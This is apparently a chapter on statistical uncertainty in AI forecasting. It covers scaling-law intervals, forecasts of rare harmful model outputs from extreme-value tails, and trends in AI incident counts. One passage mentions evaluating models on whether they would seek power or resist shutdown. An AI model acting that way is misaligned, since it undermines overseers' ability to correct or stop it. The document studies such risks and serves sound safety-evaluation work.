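| 3,000 | 2.31 | 2.10 | 2.34 |

The first two curves stay within 0.4% of each other on the small runs but are about 10% apart at a hundred times the computing power. If the floor is real, reaching a loss of 2.10 takes about 35 times as much computing power as the curve without a floor predicts. With noise of 0.5% per run, a test at the 5% significance level on the four small runs would detect the floor only about 28% of the time. The usual 95% interval around the no-floor forecast would be 2.05 to 2.15, which excludes the forecasts from both other curves. The small runs can't distinguish the third curve from the second, because the third curve's break comes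 after them.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) draws a 90% forecast band that widens with distance from the small runs, because an error in the exponent changes the forecast more the further the curve extends. It notes that the band is conditional on the assumed floor and the power law.

### The Chinchilla interval

The best-known error in a scaling interval is in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and it was not caused by choosing the model from the same data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. They concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly.

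One of their three methods fitted the curve

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Under this curve, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). They reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published plot and refitted the curve. They estimated *a* at 0.51 (standard error 0.018), about three standard errors above the published value. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one, and they calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would need about 600,000 training runs. The published value implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, which matches the refitted curve.

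The original interval was far too narrow because the team averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the value being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early in every bootstrap resample, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) measured the plot again and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It could reproduce the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the original solution, a common shortcut that also keeps the estimates close together.

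This fault would have occurred even if nobody had considered another curve, and correcting for selection wouldn't have fixed it. Using a K of 2.2 instead of 1.96, for example, would have widened the interval from 0.001 to about 0.0011. Besiroglu and colleagues made one small selection of their own in the replication, leaving out five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses. They reported the omission and showed that the original curve still fitted badly with those runs included.

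### Nearly equal fits with different forecasts

Even a perfect optimizer returns only one curve, and others may fit almost as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding the full range of forecasts from such curves. The algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit and splits the rest into smaller ones. The reported range is guaranteed to include the forecast of every curve within a chosen tolerance of the best fit.

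Two power laws with floors each fit an artificial set of runs with an error within 1% of the minimum. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also searched four published sets of training runs for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. The difference in computing power ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold, depending on the set. Part of this came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But they used a local search, which can miss extreme curves, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

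These ranges are not confidence intervals, because a 1% tolerance doesn't correspond to any stated coverage and the analysis doesn't model noise in the runs. But 1% is a strict tolerance. If the fitting error were an ordinary sum of squares, a 95% interval for one forecast from a five-parameter curve fitted to 149 runs, the number in one of the four sets, would include every fit within about 2.7% of the minimum error. With fewer runs, that cutoff would be higher. All of these curves also have the same form, so the choice between a floor and a break adds further uncertainty.

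### Choosing a form by its error on larger runs

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, models a scaling curve as several power laws joined smoothly at breaks. It reports that a few breaks are often enough and that these fits extrapolate accurately. It also notes that, with enough segments, this form can fit any smooth curve well. A close fit to the small runs is therefore weak evidence for a form with many breaks.

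Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, 2022) argue that researchers should judge scaling curves by their error on data beyond the range used for fitting. They released a benchmark of 90 tasks for this. In their own comparisons, their curve-fitting method extrapolated more accurately than earlier ones in image classification, translation and language modelling.

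Testing forms on larger runs is a better way to choose one, but it uses those runs to make the choice. Suppose four forms each give an interval that has a 50% chance of containing the loss of a larger run, independently of the others. At least one interval will contain it about 94% of the time. An analyst who keeps a form that passed and reports that its interval held has shown almost nothing, because the form's coverage on the next run is still 50%. Forms fitted to the same small runs usually make similar errors, so the real gap between the two rates is smaller, but not zero.

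An analyst can avoid choosing and testing a curve on the same runs by dividing them by size. The analyst fits each curve's parameters to the smallest runs, uses the middle ones to choose which form to keep, and tests the chosen interval once on the largest. The choice can't depend on noise in the largest runs if nobody looks at them until the form and the interval are final. If the interval fails and the analyst adds a break to the curve to repair it, the largest runs have now been used to choose the curve, and only a new run can test it. A public benchmark loses its value as a test in the same way when researchers keep adjusting their methods to it.

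Large runs are expensive, so there are usually few tests. If five independent intervals all contain their results, a true coverage of 55% still cannot be rejected at the 5% level. Establishing coverage of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 such intervals with no misses.

### Recent measurements of coverage

Many scaling studies still report no interval to test. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes earlier extrapolation methods for giving single forecasts and trains a neural network to produce a range. It reports better uncertainty estimates than standard Bayesian fitting on many real scaling curves. The range still depends on a prior, which is a distribution of scaling curves that the researchers designed.

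*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) directly measures how often results fall inside forecast bands. It uses two neural networks to forecast accuracy on various tasks, with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile that should contain 80% of the results. The band contained 74.6% for one network and 77.6% for the other. The shortfall is modest, but these figures are averages, and coverage could be much lower for the longest forecasts.

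*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores contained the observed score. Their width came mostly from scatter in the scores rather than error in estimating the curve. As with the next time-horizon score, an interval made wide by scatter can contain the observed score even if the curve has the wrong shape.

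*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fitted four scaling laws to runs with small training budgets and measured the laws' average error on larger runs. Its 95% intervals come from resampling the larger runs 10,000 times without refitting the laws. The intervals show how much the average error depends on which larger runs the researchers tested, but they leave out uncertainty from fitting the laws and from random variation in training.

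Publishing the forecast before training begins is the clearest way to keep the choice of curve separate from the test. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes an example from Marin, an open model-development project. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was at least slightly lower. But a single number can't show whether an interval has the right coverage, and a loss below the forecast is still a forecast error.

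### Forecasting rare failures from a straight tail

A safety evaluation may use a thousand queries, while a deployed model receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small evaluation in which no failure occurred. Their method has four steps:

1. For each evaluation query, estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
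2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n deployment queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a high score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, though for others it curves even far into the tail.

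Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and divided them into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets. The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, of the forecast probability for the worst query.

| Evaluation queries | 10,000 deployment queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
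| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

Larger evaluation sets helped. The errors didn't grow steadily with deployment size, but the columns for 50,000 queries and above are less reliable because each pool of 100,000 provides only one test.

Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, so the assumed shape of the tail made a large difference.

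The method did much better when the behaviour was already fairly likely. Its average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown. Jones and colleagues gave no intervals for their forecasts and listed uncertainty estimates as future work, so these tests measure forecast error but not coverage.

### How much of the tail to fit

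Fitting the line to ten scores is a choice about smoothness, much like choosing the fitting window for a trend. Using more scores makes the line less noisy but includes less extreme queries, where the tail may not yet be straight.

Even if the tail is exactly straight, an efficient estimate of its slope from the top k scores has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√k, which is 32% for ten scores and 14% for fifty. Suppose an evaluator extends the line from 1,000 queries to 100,000, the true probability for the worst of the 100,000 is 1 in 10,000, and the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become 2.7 times rarer. With ten scores, a slope error of one standard error in either direction changes the forecast to about 1 in 85 or 1 in 190 million. With fifty, the forecast becomes about 1 in 800 or 1 in 350,000.

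*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates forecast error into error from noise, from curvature of the tail, and from rare kinds of query missing from the evaluation. Noise tends to make forecasts too high with the settings Jones and colleagues used. Curvature can make them too high or too low, and missing queries make them too low.

An evaluator who tries several values of k and keeps the one with the straightest-looking tail is selecting a model from the data, and the line's standard error doesn't account for that selection. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) makes a similar point about alarm thresholds set from a fitted tail. It treats these thresholds as fitted settings without a guaranteed false-alarm rate, and says that validation must account for how the analyst chose where the tail begins.

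Changing k cannot correct for a kind of query that is missing from the evaluation. If one query in 5,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none, while a deployment of 90,000 would include about 18. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. It had done much better in the original tests, where one model had generated all the queries about a substance from the same instructions.

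Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned a small model so that its highest scores lay closer to a straight line, which reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. Training against the forecast creates a selection problem, because a model's scores might improve without the model becoming safer. They therefore recommend checking such models with measurements not used in training.

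Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one query, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one.

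They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so the forecast hardly had to extend beyond the data. Because they split the queries at random, nearly every original query had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore gives little evidence of how accurate such forecasts would be for new kinds of query or a much larger deployment.

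### Why one success does not certify the next scale

Jones and colleagues tested their method at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation. They expect it to work for billions of queries, which they describe as requiring only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is three times as far on that plot as going from 1,000 to 100,000, so an error in the slope has three times the effect on the forecast score, and a constant curvature has up to nine times. A kind of query that occurs once in ten million would probably be absent from a test with 100,000 queries but would appear about 100 times in a billion.

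The same limit applies to training runs. In the example with three scaling curves, suppose the run at 3,000 has a loss of 2.32. That counts strongly against the curve with no floor or break, but the other two are both within 1% of the result, so the test doesn't show which of them to use for the next forecast. At 10,000 times that scale, the curve with a floor predicts a loss of 1.93 and the broken curve predicts 1.75.

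Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four sets of runs, including one from a Marin report titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. Even in that set, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one differed at least 14-fold in the computing power they implied at 300 times the largest run. A developer relying on a curve at a new scale therefore needs to assume a limit on how much the curve can bend between the existing runs and that scale, even if every earlier forecast succeeded.

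## Incident counts from deployed systems

Once an AI system is in use, analysts can count its failures instead of forecasting them from test queries. An incident-rate curve shows the number of incidents in each period divided by exposure, the amount of use measured in miles driven, conversations held or systems deployed. Analysts have to decide how smooth the curve is, as they do with capability scores. But nobody knows the exposure for most kinds of AI incident, so published trends usually show raw counts. Other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, while *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI as nascent.

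### Current counts

The AI Incident Database lists harms and near harms caused by AI systems in use. Human editors review each submission, and coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that counts for past years can still change because editors keep adding older incidents.

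The database numbers its incidents in order, which gives a more recent series of counts. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new entries from August to October 2025, and Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. The numbering implies 109 entries for February to April 2026, and there were 148 for May to July. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, an increase of 210 entries in about three and a half months.

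These are dates of entry, and some of the incidents happened years earlier. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, warns in the May to July roundup against reading clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, after reports of manipulated media around its election prompted a search through older local coverage.

The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically, using a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related news events is stable. News coverage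 is a poor measure of exposure, however, because people can use a system more without journalists writing more about it.

### Models for counts, and the published fits

The simplest model treats the count in each period as a Poisson variable, which is appropriate when incidents happen independently of one another. Its variance equals its mean. If μ is the expected count at time t, the model is

log μ = log(exposure) + g(t),

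where g is the logarithm of the incident rate. A straight line for g means steady percentage growth, and a quadratic lets the growth rate change. If exposure is unknown, the analyst leaves it out, and g then describes the count instead of the rate.

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows, because one event can lead to several incidents or the underlying rate can fluctuate. The negative binomial model accounts for this with a variance of μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean count. A smaller r means more extra variation, and as r grows the model approaches the Poisson.

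Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, fitted both models to 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, from July 2014 to February 2025. With a straight line for g, the expected count grew by about 12% a year (95% interval roughly 3% to 22%). The variance was only 1.2 times the mean, so the two models gave nearly the same fit. But when they dated the incidents by the news reports instead, the trend was downward.

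For 296 deepfake incidents, they added a quadratic term after preliminary checks on the same data suggested acceleration. The term's p-value was 0.055, which takes no account of that earlier look. They then forecast monthly incidents for the following year using three methods:

| Method | Forecast per month | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA, a standard time-series model | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
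| Prophet, which extends recent trends | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
| Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |

Each interval excludes the other two forecasts. Abraham and colleagues report how they chose their models, including a comparison of eight ARIMA versions by AIC, and describe the disagreement as a sign of large uncertainty. But none of the intervals accounts for the choice of model.

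*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extended the OECD's counts to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, and presented three scenarios. Scenarios show what different assumptions imply but have no stated coverage.

### A line or a quadratic for four quarters

The four complete quarters of data, with 101, 108, 109 and 148 new database entries, are enough to show how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose an analyst treats these as Poisson counts and forecasts the count for May to July 2027, a year after the last complete quarter.

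1. The best-fitting line for g implies growth of 13% a quarter and a forecast of 226 entries. The logarithm of the forecast has a standard error of 0.228. The 95% interval therefore extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.228), or 1.56, in each direction.
2. The best-fitting quadratic has a growth rate that increases every quarter. It forecasts 1,322 entries, with a standard error of 1.35 on the log scale, which is a factor of 14 in each direction.
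3. The estimated curvature is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so a 5% test keeps the line. AIC also prefers the line, but by only 0.2 points.

The table adds two wider intervals around the line. One assumes the variance is three times the mean. The other is bias-aware and lets the annual growth rate, measured in natural logarithms, change by at most 0.5 per year, so growth could rise from the fitted 63% a year to about 169% within a year.

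| Fit | Forecast | 95% interval for the expected count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line, Poisson | 226 | 145 to 354 |
| Line, variance three times the mean | 226 | 104 to 490 |
| Line, bias-aware with M = 0.5 | 226 | 99 to 518 |
| Quadratic, Poisson | 1,322 | 94 to 18,500 |

If an analyst reports only the first row, readers can't tell that the choice between the two models was close. In the earlier line-or-quadratic example, coverage was lowest when the true curvature was about 1.1 standard errors, which is close to the curvature estimated here. Later entries don't settle which model is better, because the line predicts 157 incidents for August to October 2026 and the quadratic predicts 210, while the pace up to mid-November was about 180 a quarter.

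### Splitting the incidents into two piles

Incident counts, unlike most capability scores, can be split at random into two series that cover the same periods. The analyst tosses a fair coin to assign each incident to a series, then uses the first series to choose the curve and the second to fit it and compute the interval. If the original counts are Poisson, the two series are independent, so the choice of curve can't affect the interval's coverage.

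The proof takes one line of algebra. The probability of j incidents in the first pile and k in the second is the probability of j + k incidents in total, times the probability that the coin divides them that way:

[e^(−μ) μ^(j+k) / (j+k)!] × [(j+k)! / (j! k!)] × (1/2)^(j+k)

The factorials of j + k cancel, which leaves

[e^(−μ/2) (μ/2)^j / j!] × [e^(−μ/2) (μ/2)^k / k!].

This is the product of two Poisson probabilities, each with mean μ/2, so the counts in the two piles are independent. A Poisson count could have arisen as the sum of two independent smaller counts, and the random split produces such a pair from the total. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to many other distributions in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*.

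One possible set of coin tosses for the four quarters gives:

| | Aug–Oct 2025 | Nov–Jan | Feb–Apr 2026 | May–Jul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries | 101 | 108 | 109 | 148 |
| First pile | 48 | 57 | 52 | 77 |
| Second pile | 53 | 51 | 57 | 71 |

In the first pile, AIC again selects the line. The line fitted to the second pile forecasts 102 entries, which the analyst doubles to 204 because the pile holds half the incidents. The interval around 204 is 108 to 384, a factor of 1.89 in each direction instead of 1.56.

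On the log scale, an interval from half the incidents is about 41% wider than one from all of them. Using 30% of the incidents to choose the curve and 70% for the interval reduces the extra width to about 20%, but makes a bend harder to detect when choosing. The simultaneous intervals described earlier would be only about 14% wider for a choice between a line and a quadratic, but they require a list of curves fixed in advance. Splitting requires no such list, so the analyst can plot the incidents used for choosing, try any curve and keep whichever looks best.

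Splitting the data requires that the analyst hasn't seen the full series, but the database's totals are public. Splitting also doesn't remove bias, so the analyst still needs a limit on how much the true curve can bend.

### Clustered incidents

Splitting works for a Poisson count because two effects cancel. For a fixed total, more incidents in one pile means fewer in the other, but the total varies, and a high total tends to raise both. If a fair coin assigns each incident to a pile, the covariance between the piles is a quarter of the difference between the total's variance and its mean. For a Poisson count, the variance equals the mean, so the covariance is zero.

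When incidents cluster, the variance exceeds the mean and the piles become positively correlated. If D is the variance divided by the mean, the correlation is (D − 1)/(D + 1). The self-driving incidents have D = 1.2, which gives a correlation of only 0.09. But Abraham and colleagues also cite variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their methods section, and D = 12 gives a correlation of 0.85. They probably counted incidents in one case and news reports in the other, since the 75 self-driving incidents generated 565 reports.

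The Kosovo entries show that even a little clustering matters. If a typical quarter had 133 unrelated incidents and one batch of 15, D would be about 2.4 and the correlation between the piles about 0.42. A burst that suggested an upward bend in the first pile would then tend to appear in the second too, and the analyst would mistake it for independent confirmation.

Most of the evidence on this comes from genetic studies that count molecules in individual cells. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) found that as extra variation grows, the results of Poisson splitting approach those of using the same data twice, but are no worse.

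Neufeld, Popp and colleagues (2023), in *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, adapt the method to negative binomial counts. For each period, the analyst draws a new probability from a beta distribution centred on one half, with both parameters equal to r/2, and uses it in place of a fair coin to assign that period's incidents. The extra randomness makes the split more uneven, which exactly offsets the positive correlation. In their simulations, tests based on Poisson splits gave too many false positives, while those based on negative binomial splits kept the intended error rate, even with an estimated r.

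An incident analyst would have much more trouble estimating r than in the genetic simulations, which had hundreds of cells from which to estimate it for each gene. In the four-quarter series, the scatter around the line gives an estimate for D of 1.2, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 48. The estimate also depends on the curve, because a bend that the line misses looks like extra variation. Setting r wrongly leaves the two parts of a split correlated. If the expected count is 100 and r is 10, the variance is 11 times the mean, and a Poisson split gives a correlation of 0.83. A negative binomial split gives 0.28 if r is set to 20 and −0.27 if it is set to 5.

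If the analyst can identify the clusters, it is simpler to toss one coin per cluster and put all of its incidents in the same pile. All the Kosovo entries from that research pass, for example, would go into one pile. The piles are then independent if the clusters arrive as a Poisson process. But this leaves fewer independent units, so the analyst must also compute the interval from clusters instead of individual incidents.

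### When reporting changes

None of these methods helps if the share of incidents that people report changes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

expected count = exposure × harm per use × share reported.

Even an unlimited number of counts would determine only the product of the true number of incidents and the share reported. The database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, with an interval of 32% to 83% that allows only for Poisson noise. But a rise in the share reported from 20% to 31% would explain the whole increase. If we know only that the share was at least 25% in both years, the identified set for the change in the true number of incidents runs from a 61% fall to about a sixfold rise.

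Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries described two harmful conversations and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 estimate is much larger because some entries summarized many cases.

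They recommend estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, giving each of the four figures its own uncertainty, and not classifying the trend when the evidence is too weak. If each figure is 95% likely to be within a factor of 2 of the true value, the estimated change in harm per use could still be off by a factor of 4.

New laws will change reporting abruptly. California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues call both laws narrow because they apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be made public, so outside analysts may not see the counts.

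Suppose an analyst does have such a series, and 20 incidents happen every month. Developers report 30% of them for six months, and then a law raises the share to 90% for the next six. The expected monthly count jumps from 6 to 18. A log-linear Poisson model fitted to counts of exactly 6 and 18 gives an estimated growth rate of 14% a month, with a 95% interval of 8% to 20%, although the true growth is zero. It forecasts about 107 reports a month a year later, when the expected number is still 18. If the analyst split the incidents into two subsets, both would show the same jump.

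The analyst can add a step to the curve on the date the RAISE Act takes effect. That date is known in advance, so it isn't chosen from the data. But the step also includes any real change in risk at the same time. A developer that released a more dangerous system in January 2027 could cause the same jump in reported incidents as the Act. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs other evidence on reporting, such as an audit that compares developers' internal logs with what they reported.

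### Where the miles are known

Incident data on self-driving cars in California come much closer to the ideal. Every company that tests these cars on public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues collected 793 of these collision reports, mostly from Waymo and Cruise, and compared them with the AI Incident Database.

Between January 2019 and February 2025, the official count ranged from 0 to 22 collisions a month and the database's count from 0 to 4 incidents. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. The database's count rose slightly over the same period, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to media coverage. An analyst fitting a smooth curve to the database's counts would have missed the fall in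 collisions, however carefully they chose the curve.

Knowing the miles driven also lets researchers separate growth in risk from growth in use. If Waymo's collisions doubled while its miles tripled, its collision rate per mile would fall by a third. Abraham and colleagues divided the database's 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 per million miles. Poisson noise alone gives an interval of about 1.2 to 2.3.

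They found that this rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month and suggest that growing deployment explains the incident counts. But the p-value was 0.274, which implies an interval from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a rise of about 0.019, so the rate may not have fallen. The mileage also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Dividing Waymo's official collision count by the miles its cars drove in the same places would avoid that mismatch.

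Even then, the mix of driving can change, and freeway and city miles carry different risks. The analyst would still have to choose how smooth to assume the rate is. But with mandatory reports and matching miles, a log-linear or log-quadratic curve would describe collisions per mile, and splitting the collisions could correct for the choice between the two curves.
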